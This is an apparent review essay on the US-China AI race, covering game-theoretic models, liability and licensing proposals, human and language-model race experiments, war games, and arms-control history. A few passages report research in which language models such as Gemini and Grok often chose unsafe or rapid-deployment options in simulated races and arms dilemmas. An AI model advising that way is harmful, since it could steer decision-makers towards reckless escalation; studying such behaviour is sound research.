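Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue the opposite, that a close race gives rivals a reason to cooperate. Their Lawfare essay followed the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a model that matched some recent American ones. They compare the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a head start of nine and a half miles should run, but two runners on the same starting line should agree to call off the race.

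Goldstein and Salib also consider a race with momentum, in which each further step ahead is worth more than the last. The first steps away from a tie are worth the least, so tied rivals gain little by spending more. But the tie is also fragile, because once one country gets slightly ahead, its next step is worth more. The footrace model assumes that the runners can cancel the race together, which sceptics doubt. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that each country would worry that the other was racing in secret.

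The formulas in Roussel and colleagues' appendix suggest that both arguments are partly right. If the winner takes everything and the more capable state usually wins, two equally capable states can sustain a joint pause once a loss of control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. That threshold rises to 2.8 if one state would win 73 per cent of the time, and to 4.2 if one is almost certain to win. A state that is far behind has less reason to keep to a pause, because it would hardly ever win without racing, and its recklessness can cause a catastrophe only if it wins.

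A truce is easiest to sustain between equals. But unless a loss of control is at least about 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good, each would still race if it expected the other to, so mistrust could lead both to race. Racing is also more dangerous between equals, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if both race. When one state is far enough ahead to win 95 per cent of the time, it would rather pause, and the chance of catastrophe is only about 3 per cent even if the laggard races.

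Cutting the winner's advantage by 30 per cent also helps, lowering the figure for level states from 1.6 to about 0.8. It is unknown whether any government thinks a loss of control would be that bad. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and new AI safety institutes as signs of growing concern, but none of these shows how governments weigh a catastrophe against winning.

### Punishing the reckless and rewarding the careful

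Competitors can also put pressure on one another. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, a 2020 preprint by Han, Pereira and colleagues, models a race in which developers compete over many rounds for a large prize. Unsafe developers move faster, but a disaster may wipe out everything they have earned. Over time, developers copy whoever is doing best.

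If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, there are again three ranges of risk. Below a 33 per cent chance of disaster, the extra speed is worth the danger for both the developer and the group. Above 78 per cent, developers choose safety without encouragement. Between those figures, everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads because unsafe developers outcompete safe ones.

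Han and colleagues then let safe developers punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to work with them. Safe developers can also reward one another with knowledge or staff. Doing either slows the developer who does it. In one simulation, the chance of disaster was 75 per cent, and a developer who punished or rewarded another lost as much speed as the other lost or gained. The whole population was unsafe 34 per cent of the time with punishment and 90 per cent of the time with rewards. Rewards worked better only when the giver gave up a lot of speed and the recipient gained much more.

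Copying a rival's last move did not help, because an unsafe developer keeps its head start from the first round and takes the prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can deter each other because the race has no finish line, so a firm that speeds up still has profits to lose when its rival responds.

When the risk is low, very effective punishment suppresses fast development that would have benefited everyone. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Rewards do not have this effect, so the researchers prefer them when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is. They prefer sanctions when the danger is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products.

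Their advice applies only partly to a shared hazard. In their model, a disaster ruins the developer that caused it and leaves its rivals unharmed. If a disaster would ruin everyone, being too lenient is a much worse mistake than being too strict, and there is less reason to wait until the danger is certain before imposing sanctions.

### Practical levers and their limits

Liability lowers the payoff from racing. In the original example, where the advantage is 3, racing beats restraint by 1, so an expected penalty above 1 would make both states hold back.

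Tan proposes that developers deposit money with an independent custodian before they deploy AGI, and forfeit it if they deploy without a safety certificate. To stop premature deployment completely, the deposit would have to be twice each state's loss from the disaster, or 200 with the numbers above. That figure comes from Tan's formula, in which developers lose the deposit only if the system fails. If they lost it after any uncertified deployment, as he describes, 100 would be enough. Either way, Tan concedes that no company or state could post a deposit large enough to cover a global catastrophe, but he argues that smaller deposits would still deter premature deployment, especially where the disaster is survivable.

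Liability also needs someone to enforce it. A national government can fine a company, but no court can make the United States or China pay. A state that expects victory to bring lasting dominance might be willing to forfeit the deposit.

Licensing forbids deployment until a system has passed certain tests, so regulators don't need to put a price on catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. A broad licence that delayed ordinary medical software along with dangerous systems could also easily make a law-abiding state lose more than an eighth of its civil gains, which was enough to restart the race in the example. Licences that cover only the most dangerous capabilities would avoid this, if regulators can identify those capabilities.

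Sharing the benefits reduces the winner's advantage. One proposal is a windfall clause, a promise that the winner will hand over part of its exceptional gains. With Tan's numbers, the loser would have to receive about 45 per cent of the prize to remove both sides' reason to deploy too early. But the promise falls due when the winner is at its strongest, and nobody may be able to enforce it. Military superiority is also harder to divide than profits.

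Goldstein and Salib propose that the United States and China set up a joint AI laboratory, which would avoid the need for a later payment. Each country would appoint a chief executive and take half of the tax revenue, and both would get the most powerful systems at the same time. But the laboratory would have to stay ahead of every secret national project. It would also give both governments whatever dangerous capabilities it developed, so it would limit the race for advantage but not necessarily dangerous deployments.

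Governments could also put a charge on the computing power that AI development needs. A flat charge would do little to discourage racing if racing and restrained states used the same amount, because both would pay the same. The charge would have to be higher for frontier development than for civil uses, so someone would have to know what the chips were being used for.

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a voluntary scheme. A regulator would help AI laboratories find partners to share computing power and data with, and charge a fee for each deal. The fee would equal the expected harm from speeding up the race and would fund alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Laboratories would join because the regulator would save them the trouble of arranging deals, so the scheme would not need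 a world government.

Setting the fee would require estimating the cost of a catastrophe, which nobody can do confidently. The deals also speed up the laboratories, and some alignment research makes models more capable as well as safer. Kapelko acknowledges that if too much of the money ends up making models more capable, every additional deal makes the race more dangerous. The proposal appears in a single-author preprint, and nobody has tried it.

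Subsidies for safety research can backfire through the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues describe. In the example with an advantage of 1.5, if research halves each racer's chance of causing a disaster, racing alone gives a state 4.5, more than the 4 it gets when both hold back, and racing becomes the better choice whatever the other state does. Both states then race and get 2 each.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, faster safety research favours pacing, because firms can develop faster without danger and so give up less by not racing. In the example with a constant risk, if the threshold rises at three quarters of full speed instead of half, the range in which both racing and pacing can last falls from between 5 and 10 per cent a year to between 2.5 and 5. Racing is then no longer stable at a risk of 7 per cent, as it was before. But if the risk grows in proportion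 to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI.

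## Experiments and surveys: how people and language models behave in a race

In the formal models, competitors give up safety whenever doing so raises their expected payoff. Real people may calculate less carefully, or react to a rival in ways the models leave out. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave by having pairs race each other for money. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 of them finished.

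### A race for two pounds

Each participant ran an imaginary company that competed with one other company to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A Safe choice moved a company forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and earned more points straight away. The table gives one player's points per round.

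| Own choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it had a 20 per cent chance of ending, so the expected length was nine rounds. When the race ended, the company that had gone further won 100 points, worth £2. If the two were level, each got 50 points.

A winner could still suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. In the 60 per cent group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

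Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each if the maximum risk was 10 per cent, but only 27 if it was 60 per cent and 7 if it was 90 per cent. But a player whose rival always chose Safe could win a nine-round race by choosing Unsafe just once, at a risk of no more than 10 per cent.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but both groups chose it about 56 per cent of the time from the second round on. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk to predict recklessness in the race. They measured this appetite beforehand by having each participant pick one of six gambles on a coin flip, but it did not predict recklessness.

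After seeing these results, the researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent. Its members chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, significantly more often than the other groups in a simple comparison. But 69 per cent of them were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the group where the maximum risk was 60 per cent and 43 per cent in the group where it was 90 per cent. When the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk, and allowed for paired players influencing each other, the difference was no longer significant.

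Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent cut the expected payoff of two reckless players by three quarters, yet people played much as before. This is awkward for proposals that rely on deterring recklessness by making its consequences worse. Part of the reason may be that a single Unsafe choice still carried little risk, which rose only from about 7 to 10 per cent. That cannot be the whole reason, because most players chose Unsafe far more than once.

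### Copying and catching up

The study's title comes from results the researchers found by exploring the data afterwards. They examined how earlier events in the race related to a player's next choice. The table gives the results from their fullest model. The odds are the chance of an Unsafe choice divided by the chance of a Safe one.

| Earlier in the race | Coefficient | Odds of choosing Unsafe |
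|---|---|---|
| The rival chose Unsafe in the last round | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 1.8 times as high |
| The player was one step further ahead | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | A quarter lower |
| The player chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.217 (p between 0.05 and 0.1) | 1.2 times as high |

The first figure is for a player who had just chosen Safe in a roughly level race, and the second is for races in which both players had just chosen Safe.

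People were more likely to be reckless after their rival had been reckless. This is the best supported of the three findings, but it depends on the statistical method. The preregistered model allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, and in that model the coefficient for the rival's last move drops to 0.282 (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

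The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. The effect of race position is no longer significant if the model leaves out first-round choices (p = 0.113). It also disappears for players who had just chosen Unsafe, who were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again when ahead.

The finding fits Stafford and colleagues' theory, which predicts that some laggards will gamble. But the experiment's rules gave laggards another reason to be reckless. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player too far behind to catch up could collect the higher pay for Unsafe choices without risk.

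Exploratory findings deserve less weight because researchers who test many possible relationships will find a few that are significant by chance. A p-value of 0.048 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and a second experiment could easily produce one above it. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this, and they warn that their coefficients do not show what caused a player's choices.

The risk in this experiment was private, which is an even larger limitation for the question of shared hazards. A setback cost the winner its earnings but did not affect the rival's, much as a company bears the loss when its rushed product fails in the market. The experiment therefore cannot show how people behave when a rival's recklessness might ruin them too. They might be more careful, because more is at stake, or less careful, because their own restraint removes only part of the danger.

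### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, a group that included Fernández Domingos and Han had seven language models play the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) compares the models with the human players over the first five rounds. The people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was close to that at 54 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it less often (17 per cent), as did Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 (22 per cent) and Claude Opus 5 (33 per cent). Google's three Gemini models chose it more often, at 73 to 83 per cent.

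Most of the models also varied less than people from one race to the next. Eleven patterns of play covered 87 per cent of the players' records, and people used all of them. Claude Opus 5 followed only two, both beginning with two Safe choices. Almost all of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three cautious patterns. GPT-5.4-nano was less predictable, and about half of its races fitted none of the eleven.

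Some models changed their choices with the level of risk far more than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han's theoretical model predicts a similar pattern for players who reliably copy whichever strategy earns most. At the theoretical model's main setting, 99 per cent of choices are Unsafe at the lowest risk and 2 per cent at the highest. GPT-5-nano, by contrast, was cautious at every level of risk.

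Pham and colleagues told the model how each company's executive felt about risk, using one of six levels from very cautious to very fond of risk. Changing this description alone from the lowest level to the highest raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured appetite for risk had made no difference.

The team also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither rate rose or fell steadily as players were added. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, and each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races, so the experiment cannot settle the disagreement between Polborn's two papers about whether extra competitors add to the danger.

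It is also unclear how well language models can follow such a game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the seven players. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a round would change the race only 22 per cent of the time. A model can therefore produce a series of sensible-looking moves without tracking who is winning.

### Language models in an arms race

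*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on single decisions in stories about dangerous situations. It used another model, GPT-5.1, to turn entries in a public catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios, each built on one of six simple games. In one prisoner's dilemma, the model plays a defence minister who must choose between accepting verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and deploying them quickly, while a rival faces the same choice. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose to deploy quickly, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept limits.

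Each model in effect played against itself. Across all the prisoner's dilemmas, the models reached the best outcome for both sides 47 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 98 per cent of cases, GPT-5.2 in 59 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro in 9 per cent and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2 per cent.

Restraint should be easier in stag hunts, where each side wants to hold back if the other does. The average was higher than in the prisoner's dilemmas, at 57 per cent, but several models did worse. GPT-5.2 reached the best outcome in only 31 per cent of stag hunts, even though its counterpart was a copy of itself. A shared interest in restraint was not enough when the model could not be sure what its counterpart would do.

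The models' choices also depended on how the problem was presented. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story from the prisoner's dilemma and left only the payoffs, the models chose the selfish option about 91 per cent of the time. A model advising on a weapons negotiation may therefore recommend something different if it is given only a table of numbers than if it is given a description of the people involved.

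The researchers then added institutions to the scenarios and tested them on six models. A trusted mediator, who privately recommends an action to each side, raised the share of best outcomes across all the games by 31 percentage points. Binding contracts raised it by only 3, in part because some promises of restraint can invite the other side to take advantage. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. When a model learned from the contract that its opponent would swerve, it often drove straight on, and the share of crashes rose from 6 to 38 per cent.

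These results are little evidence of how a human minister would decide. They would matter if ministers or generals took advice from language models, because the choice of model could then determine whether they were advised to race. Most of the 15 models are also from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### War games

Unlike the race experiment, war games put people in the roles of governments and companies and let them negotiate. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams, usually of two or three people each, play the United States, China and two technology companies.

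Each turn, a team chooses up to two political actions and divides its research effort among different kinds of AI. It can keep either decision secret from the other teams. A facilitator works out what happens and tells the players. The game builds towards AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A roll of the dice usually decides whether the systems the teams have built are safe.

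When all research was public, the companies almost always raced each other, and they stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it themselves. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn. Spying and deception were widespread. For example, the Microsoft team signed a treaty not to advance AI until the safety research was complete, then kept advancing it in secret.

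Races often ended in conflict, with the losing side using military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Some led to last-minute negotiations, but the two states usually failed to agree on terms. When the teams drafted an agreement in a hurry, one side often broke it, and the game ended in cyberattacks or fighting. The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed to thorough verification.

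The facilitators also came to believe that a good outcome depends on guaranteeing the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments. Over time they became more willing to accept China winning the race, especially with such a guarantee. In the formal models' terms, the guarantee would reduce the winner's advantage.

However, these findings are the recollections of three facilitators who also designed the game and wrote the paper. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They built the game so that companies would outpace governments that did not act early. Companies did so in most sessions, but this is not independent evidence that they would in the real world. Most groups joined by word of mouth, and in at least 25 sessions more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

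The deception is better evidence because the players chose it, although the rules made secrecy easy. The late collapse of agreements may be partly due to the format, since a team that breaks a treaty in the last turn faces no later consequences.

RAND has run exercises that resemble a meeting of the US government's national security officials. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learn from American intelligence that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks the government for direct support. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and the group has to recommend a course of action to the president.

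Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage over the rest favoured a more aggressive response, even though it would mean cutting short the government's normal procedures.

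In these exercises, people who received the same briefing differed in how they weighed the value of winning against the harm from a disaster, the trade-off that determines which game the rivals are playing. They also wanted the government to be able to check the technical claims itself, because both the Chinese timetable and the American company's announcement might be wrong.

Two Moonshots is part of a larger series. Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios, each run lasting about two hours, with policymakers, researchers and industry leaders. Another scenario concerns a shared hazard, the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe running it ten times with 119 participants, including senior government officials.

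### What people want and what governments do

Surveys ask people what they believe or want, without making them choose against a rival. In the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites, the median estimates of the risk are between 5 and 10 per cent. Someone who accepts those figures might still want to race. If the figures describe the chance that the winner loses control, pausing together is better than winning alone only when a disaster is at least 19 times as bad as victory is good, at a 5 per cent risk, or 9 times as bad, at 10 per cent. To find out whether people would want to race, a survey would have to ask how bad they think a disaster would be compared with how good victory would be, as well as how likely they think a disaster is.

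Opinion polls, which Roussel and colleagues cite as a sign of growing concern, face a similar difficulty. Two people might both tell a pollster that AI should slow down. One might mean that everybody should, but still want their own country to race regardless of what China does. The other might want their own country to slow down as long as China did. To distinguish them, pollsters would have to ask what the respondent's country should do if China slows down and if it doesn't. They would also have to specify uses of AI, because a person who opposes autonomous weapons may be keen on faster drug discovery.

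Governments differ from the players in the race experiment in ways that could make them either safer or more reckless. Players had two minutes for each decision and could not talk to their rivals. Governments can negotiate, inspect and change their minds over years, but they also have elections and armed forces. Because the players could not make agreements, the experiment cannot show whether an agreement would have lasted.

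For companies, the most useful finding is probably the tentative one that people copy their rivals' safety choices. If a developer is more likely to cut safety after a rival has visibly done so, one careless release could lower standards across the industry. People in the experiment were also more careful after a rival had made a Safe choice, so restraint might spread too. But they were playing for £2, and AI companies may behave differently because their boards answer to investors who have put in billions.

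## Arms-control history: how rivals limited some weapons and went on competing

Several times in the twentieth century, rival governments agreed to limit one kind of weapon while they went on competing in others.

### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships faster than they could comfortably afford. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. The treaty capped the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and, with a few exceptions, stopped their construction for ten years. New capital ships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

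| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 held each cruiser, a smaller and faster ship than a battleship, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit how many a navy could have. All five navies it covered were soon building cruisers of about 10,000 tons. In 1927 a conference in Geneva broke down because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruiser numbers. Britain, the United States and Japan capped their cruiser fleets in the London Naval Treaty of 1930. Japan announced in 1934 that it was withdrawing from the Washington treaty, and the limits in both treaties lapsed at the end of 1936.

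Neither treaty provided for inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, show that spies and newspapers were enough, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of any new one. Spies could not tell if a ship was slightly over the tonnage limit, and both Italy and Japan built cruisers heavier than the treaty allowed, but a large excess would have been obvious. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the treaties held down spending on big warships for over a decade, even as other kinds of arming continued.

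A limit on AI might have the same side effect. If an agreement barred models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, developers would have a strong incentive to build the best model they could just below that threshold.

### Missiles and warheads

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The Americans could keep 1,054 on land and up to 710 on submarines, while the Soviets could keep 1,618 on land and up to 950 on submarines. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to defending two sites against incoming missiles, with 100 interceptors at each, because both feared that wider defences would undermine deterrence. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each.

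Neither agreement limited how many warheads a missile could carry. In 1970 the Americans had begun to deploy missiles with several warheads, each of which could hit a different target. They put three on each of 550 Minuteman III missiles, for a total of 1,650. The Soviets followed with missiles that carried as many as ten. Between 1970 and 1980 the number of American strategic warheads more than doubled and the Soviet number more than tripled.

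Each side used satellites to check the other's compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Satellites could count silos but could not see how many warheads were inside a missile's nose. After the two governments limited silos, the competition moved to the number of warheads on each missile.

The two superpowers also had different reasons for signing. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and advantage at once in negotiating the ABM Treaty. The launcher freeze suited the United States because it stopped a Soviet build-up while the Americans were adding no launchers, and left them free to add warheads, where they were ahead. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, thinks that both superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics.

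The agreements still had some value. The ABM Treaty lasted from 1972 until the United States withdrew in 2002, and no race to build nationwide missile defences took place in that time. Wolfsthal (2020) writes in *Why Arms Control?* that verified agreements arguably kept the nuclear race from getting worse. This is hard to prove, because warhead numbers grew after 1972 and nobody can observe the race that would have happened without the agreements. But the history suggests that a government will look for limits that steer the competition towards its own strengths. An AI agreement that both Washington and Beijing like may therefore leave each free to continue the dangerous activities it is best at.

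### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans a whole class of weapon. States may not develop, produce or stockpile biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Because the ban depends on purpose, states could continue vaccine research, medicine and defensive work, even when these used the same microbes and equipment as a weapons programme.

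The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union sponsored the Biological Weapons Convention but expanded its own biological weapons programme after signing. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation set up in the 1970s that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. A scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 revealed the programme's size, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. The breach had lasted for most of two decades, and foreign governments learned about it mainly through the accident and defectors.

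From 1995 to 2001, negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States then rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

Biological arms control is the least reassuring precedent for AI because the equipment also has peaceful uses. Battleships and missile silos are easy to recognise, but a fermenter that grows anthrax can also be used to make a vaccine. Similarly, the same chips can train a model to design drugs or to attack computer networks.

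### After New START

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. Signed in 2010, it let each country deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026), it also limited each side to 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not, and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The treaty was the latest in a series that, as the American non-profit NTI notes, helped to reduce the world's stockpile from 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000.

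Inspections under New START ended long before the treaty's limits did. The Covid-19 pandemic halted them in 2020, and Russia suspended its compliance with the treaty in February 2023 (Breaking Defense, 2026). Both governments then relied largely on their own intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American assessment that Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

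In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the main numerical limits for another year, without verification. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but according to the Federation he apparently did not respond to the proposal before the treaty ran out. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that Washington had announced no plan to keep to the limits. The day after the treaty ran out, Thomas DiNanno, the American official in charge of arms control, told a conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one nuclear power no longer made sense when the United States faced several, RFE/RL reported.

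The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, warned senators about the danger of dropping the limits. If the United States began to deploy more warheads, she said, Russia could add warheads to its own missiles faster.

Six months later the two countries still had no limits, and the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* that Washington had declined to discuss extending the previous ones. By November Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, which was reluctant because its arsenal is much smaller. He met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen that month. The three leaders agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova (2026) in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid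 EU Militarization*, published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, but this is a much weaker commitment than a ceiling on warheads.

New START's last years suggest that limits can hold for a while without inspections, provided each side can still see roughly what the other has. They also show how an agreement between two rivals weakens as a third catches up. An American-Chinese agreement on AI would face the same problem if developers in other countries came close to the frontier.

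### What inspectors might learn

States rarely accept inspections, even though inspections can settle doubts about cheating. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because an inspection thorough enough to prove that a state is keeping its word may also show its rival how to defeat it.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. In each period, a secret programme succeeds with probability *λ*. If it doesn't succeed, the watcher detects it with probability *τ*. Arming costs *k*, and success brings the cheat a gain of *G*. *S* is what the two states save by keeping the agreement instead of racing or fighting, and so the most that the watcher could offer as a reward for restraint. If one leaves out the discount on future payoffs, an agreement can deter cheating as long as

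[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is the reward a cheating state would lose, multiplied by the chance that its programme becomes known. (A successful programme always becomes known, because the state then wants its rival to know about it.) The right side is what the state can expect to gain by cheating.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1. If a secret programme has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in each period, the watcher must be able to detect it a third of the time. If the chance is 20 per cent, the required detection rate rises to 88 per cent. A technology that a state can develop quickly in secret therefore needs much closer monitoring, which makes an agreement on AI harder if software can improve within months.

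States also face a limit on how closely they can monitor each other. Suppose that any inspection able to detect cheating more than 60 per cent of the time would reveal so much about a state's defences that its rival would rather attack than keep the agreement. The two states could then restrict the slower technology but not the faster one. Coe and Vaynman find that without such a limit on monitoring, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

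Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that guarded him. Inspectors had good reason to want access to that office, because it had also been responsible for hiding the weapons programmes. But letting them in could have put Saddam at risk, because the United States was trying to have him overthrown and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide, and this contributed to the war of 2003.

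Fear of exposure also stopped the naval powers from extending their limits to armies and air forces. Limits on these forces required inspections, since a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers and a country with conscription could expand its army fast. Britain refused inspections because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low and it did not want France, which relied on a British guarantee against Germany, to find out.

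The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a category of American and Soviet land-based missiles, shows that rivals can sometimes verify a ban without exposing the design of permitted weapons. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. The negotiators eventually settled for access to a single missile factory and a sensor at its exit. The sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type but revealed nothing about the design of the permitted missiles made there.

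An inspector at an AI data centre would face the same difficulty as one at a missile factory. To find out whether a developer was training a banned model, the inspector might have to see the developer's trade secrets or military work on the same machines. Rivals would accept an agreement much more readily if they had an equivalent of that sensor, a tool that showed whether a banned training run was under way and revealed nothing else. Using a neutral inspectorate might also help, but only if neither side believed the other had planted spies in it, as the CIA did with weapons inspectors in Iraq.

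Coe and Vaynman mention another option in a footnote. The powers of the 1920s and 1930s could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could have checked compliance without inspectors, because nobody would have had to tell a lorry from a military vehicle. But the civilian economy would have lost its lorries. A moratorium on all frontier AI would likewise avoid the need to tell civilian from military systems, but it would also hold back civilian uses. A complete ban also makes cheating more rewarding. Coe and Vaynman point out that a secret bomb matters more when the agreed limit is zero than when each side may have a hundred. The same would probably be true of a secret frontier model if everyone else had stopped.

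### Which technologies states have managed to limit

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) identify two properties that affect how hard a technology is to limit. One is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. This depends on how the equipment looks, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it. The other is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely if military and civilian versions look alike, and they see more that is unrelated to the agreement if the technology is widely used.

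Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapon technologies. Some changed category over time, which gives 29 cases.

| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Cases | Cases with an agreement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | 2 | 2 | Long-range missiles after 1970 |
| Easy to tell apart | High | 16 | 16 (3 imposed on defeated countries) | Warships |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | 6 | 3 | Nuclear technology |
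| Hard to tell apart | High | 5 | 1 | Cyber weapons |

They call the last group the "dead zone". The only agreement in it is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they regard as flawed because nobody can verify compliance. Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, so states could let inspectors into their power stations without also exposing their armed forces.

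Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the two were easier to distinguish, because the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch pads. Satellites became harder to distinguish from weapons. In 1967, when satellites were simple and few, the Outer Space Treaty could ban nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections. Between 1978 and 1989 three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed, because by then a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and the Soviets wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon.

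Coe and Vaynman credit the success of SALT I to better satellite surveillance, whereas Vaynman and Volpe argue that the rockets had become easier to tell apart. Both changes probably helped, but the priority for AI depends on which mattered more. If surveillance did, governments should invest in better ways of watching data centres, but if it mattered more that the rockets were distinguishable, developers might have to keep dangerous work on separate and recognisable machines.

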